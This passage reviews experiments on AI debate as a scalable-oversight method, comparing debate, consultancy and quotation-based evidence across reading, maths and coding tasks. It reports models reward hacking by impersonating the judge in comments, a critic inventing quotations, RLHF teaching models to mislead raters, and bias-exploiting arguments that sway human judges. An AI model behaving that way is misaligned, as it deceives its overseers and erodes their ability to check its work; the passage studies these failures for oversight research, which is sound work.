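The round robin is closer to debate because each pair plays several turns, though only search agents respond to their rivals. Comparing search agents with learned agents therefore gives a rough idea of how much interaction helped. The BERT base search agent beat the learned agent by 2.0 points on DREAM and 1.1 on high-school exams, but lost by 0.4 on long RACE passages. The search agent also queries the judge directly, which may explain even this small advantage.

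Because search agents are greedy, they also can't allow for a rival undoing a sentence's effect on the next turn. The players in Irving and colleagues' digit game ran 10,000 simulated continuations before revealing each pixel, so they could avoid moves that the opponent would exploit. Having the last move helped in that game. With six pixels, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. The gap widened in a harder version, where the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit. There the honest player won 81.5% of games moving second and 67.4% moving first.

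Perez and colleagues cite *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) as similar earlier work. In that experiment, pairs of crowd workers who disagreed argued with each other in a chat window. They had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place, which was hard because the official rules are complicated. Workers' accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after these discussions. In a comparison group, workers read one prewritten justification for the opposing answer and could then change their minds, and their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. The 2019 test is much more like reading a fixed justification than like the chat discussions.

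The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttal. A discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, while reading a justification took 14. Workers also used the chats to clarify the task's rules, and none of them had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, whereas most of the 2019 agents argue for wrong answers. The result makes it plausible that back-and-forth argument would have added something to the 2019 design, but later results are mixed. On code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that rebuttals added nothing to an opening speech.

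## What have later debate experiments shown about the same ideas?

The 2019 agents could only quote from a passage, and in the tests with people they never responded to one another. In later experiments, both sides could write arguments, and in some, researchers trained language models to win the debates. Most of this work is part of research on *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't check without help.

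### Quotations and written arguments

Perez was one of three joint first authors of *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers took the role of the evidence agents. They read the stories and argued for the answers they were assigned, whether right or wrong. For each answer, they gave one to three quotations and an argument of at most 500 characters. They earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer.

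The 194 judges were Mechanical Turk workers who had 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer. They could open the story in every condition. In one they had only the story, in another they also had both writers' quotations, and in a third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

Judges were most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. The quotations may have helped partly by showing judges where to look, since the story was too long to read in 90 seconds and clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the two writers worked independently and never addressed each other's claims.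 The group's next experiment added a second turn, but the arguments still didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) used a *hidden-passage setting*, in which the debaters can read the story but the judge sees only what they quote or say. The same study introduced *consultancy* as a comparison, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Debate beat consultancy when people did the debating, but not when language models did.

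Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a positive result with language models as debaters. They list the 2019 paper among earlier debate experiments, but note that its debaters were "limited to extracting relevant statements from a source text". In their main tests, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read a QuALITY story and defended opposing answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges were told to trust only those. In the comparison condition, a single consultant could write twice as much per argument, so that judges read about the same amount as in a debate.

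| What the judge had | Model judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 92.5 | 89 or more |

For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between judging with no help and judging with the whole story. The gain for human judges is less exact because the 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, while the debate and consultancy figures come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

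Much of the judges' accuracy seems to have come from the quotations. In a further test with a model judge, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. The quotation-only version is close to the 2019 design. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main tests because people find them more natural to read. Even so, 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

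People still chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases, the debater with the right answer had quoted badly, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question. In consultancy, judges usually chose wrongly because they could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Finding the best sentence for a given answer, the task of the 2019 agents, was thus still a weak point for a much larger model.

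### Persuasion as a training signal

The learned agents in Perez et al. (2019) used the judge's probabilities as training targets and needed no answer key. Khan and colleagues optimised for persuasion more as a search agent does. In their main tests, a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most convincing one.

They ranked 20 debaters of varying strength in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. Judges gave more accurate verdicts when the debaters had won more in the tournament, because optimising for persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. But judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive.

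Part of the result for consultants is arithmetic. Suppose the judge sides with a consultant at rate $r$ when the assigned answer is right and at rate $w$ when it is wrong. Each case makes up half of the tests, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-w}{2}$$

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the model judge in the 2024 experiment agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, because the consultant is right half the time. A judge who agrees 90% of the time can't exceed 60% accuracy, even if every disagreement is with a consultant who is wrong. Debate has no such ceiling, because agreeing with one debater means disagreeing with the other.

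One-sided persuasion is also a worry in ordinary training. Many companies train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wen and colleagues (2024), including Perez, found that this can teach models to mislead the people who rate them. Bowman and colleagues (2022), also including Perez, tested whether a model's help could bring non-experts' answers closer to expert level.

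Training models to debate took longer to show a benefit. In 2023 Radhakrishnan, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models for a single turn of debate on QuALITY and found no significant increase in judge accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues had more success training Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in the hidden-passage setting with two turns per side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to give well-calibrated verdicts. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

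Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of training. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the version before debate training. Consultants trained in the same way quoted less, although that trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. Their training had no clear effect on judge accuracy.

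Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefit of hearing two sides from the benefit of letting the sides respond:

| What the judge read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68 |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72 |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Cases written independently and read together are the closest match to the pooled evidence in Perez et al. (2019). They account for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The other two points can't be credited to rebuttal alone, because the debaters had also trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues likewise found that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

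### When the judge can see the whole task

In the hidden-passage setting, debate may help mainly by giving the judge text it lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than on reading questions, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

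*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain when debate works in such cases. The study used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, the stronger model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

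Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by helping judges reject wrong solutions, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge in one of the unsuccessful pairings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those with a critic present. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

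The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and later speeches changed few verdicts. Responding to the other side may still be useful, because the critic had already seen the proposed solution when it wrote that message and could point to a specific mistake. The 2019 agents couldn't do this in the human tests.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a critic during training. They trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve competition-style maths problems, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker Gemini model, the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. The model had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training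 it did this in about 90% of its solutions.

In the debate version, a critic earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady instead of falling. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A quotation checker like the one in the 2024 reading experiment would catch the made-up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restricts the players. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from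 Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### Do arguments that persuade one judge persuade others?

Perez et al. (2019) found that sentences chosen to convince one model often persuaded other models and people. Arnesen and colleagues tested for similar transfer by giving their debaters' and consultants' speeches to a second judge, GPT-4o, which they had not trained. Across training checkpoints, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Consultants had apparently learned habits that worked specifically on their own judge, while debaters had learned more general ones. Because the correlations are across checkpoints, they don't show how often the two judges agreed on individual debates.

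It is less certain that results with model judges carry over to people. Khan and colleagues' model judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5 as a debater, but the two produced very similar results with human judges.

Persuading several judges also doesn't make an answer true. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it approved. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other companies also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after this training, with Llama rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma from 76% to 92%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

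Nobody argued the other side in this experiment, and Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. But this worked because the judge could solve at least 90% of those problems itself, so the method offers little help with questions the judge can't answer itself.

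In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (October 2026) took manipulations that had worked on models and tested them on people. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side argued that the culprit was guilty and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using early framing (anchoring), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They told the debaters not to invent facts. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side whose speeches were rewritten and moved none away.

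Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Manipulations screened on models can therefore also sway people, but the experiment didn't test whether screening made them more effective, because it included no unscreened manipulations.

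It is weaker evidence against debate itself. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the manipulated side, so the opponent could not expose a fallacy or explain the jargon. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories used only one speaking order, so some of that gap could come from differences in how difficult the stories were.

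In another October study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments involved 507 people, and the researchers balanced each group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate test, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a consultant, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

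The improvement after debate is significant, but the final accuracy is modest. The percentages correspond to groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance and about 1.2 above the consultancy group's final score. Part of the difference in improvement between the two protocols comes from the debate group's lower starting point.

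The results for model judges are more mixed than the title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from true or false beliefs, to imitate the people's prior opinions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Without those instructions, the five proprietary models already answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than the people did.
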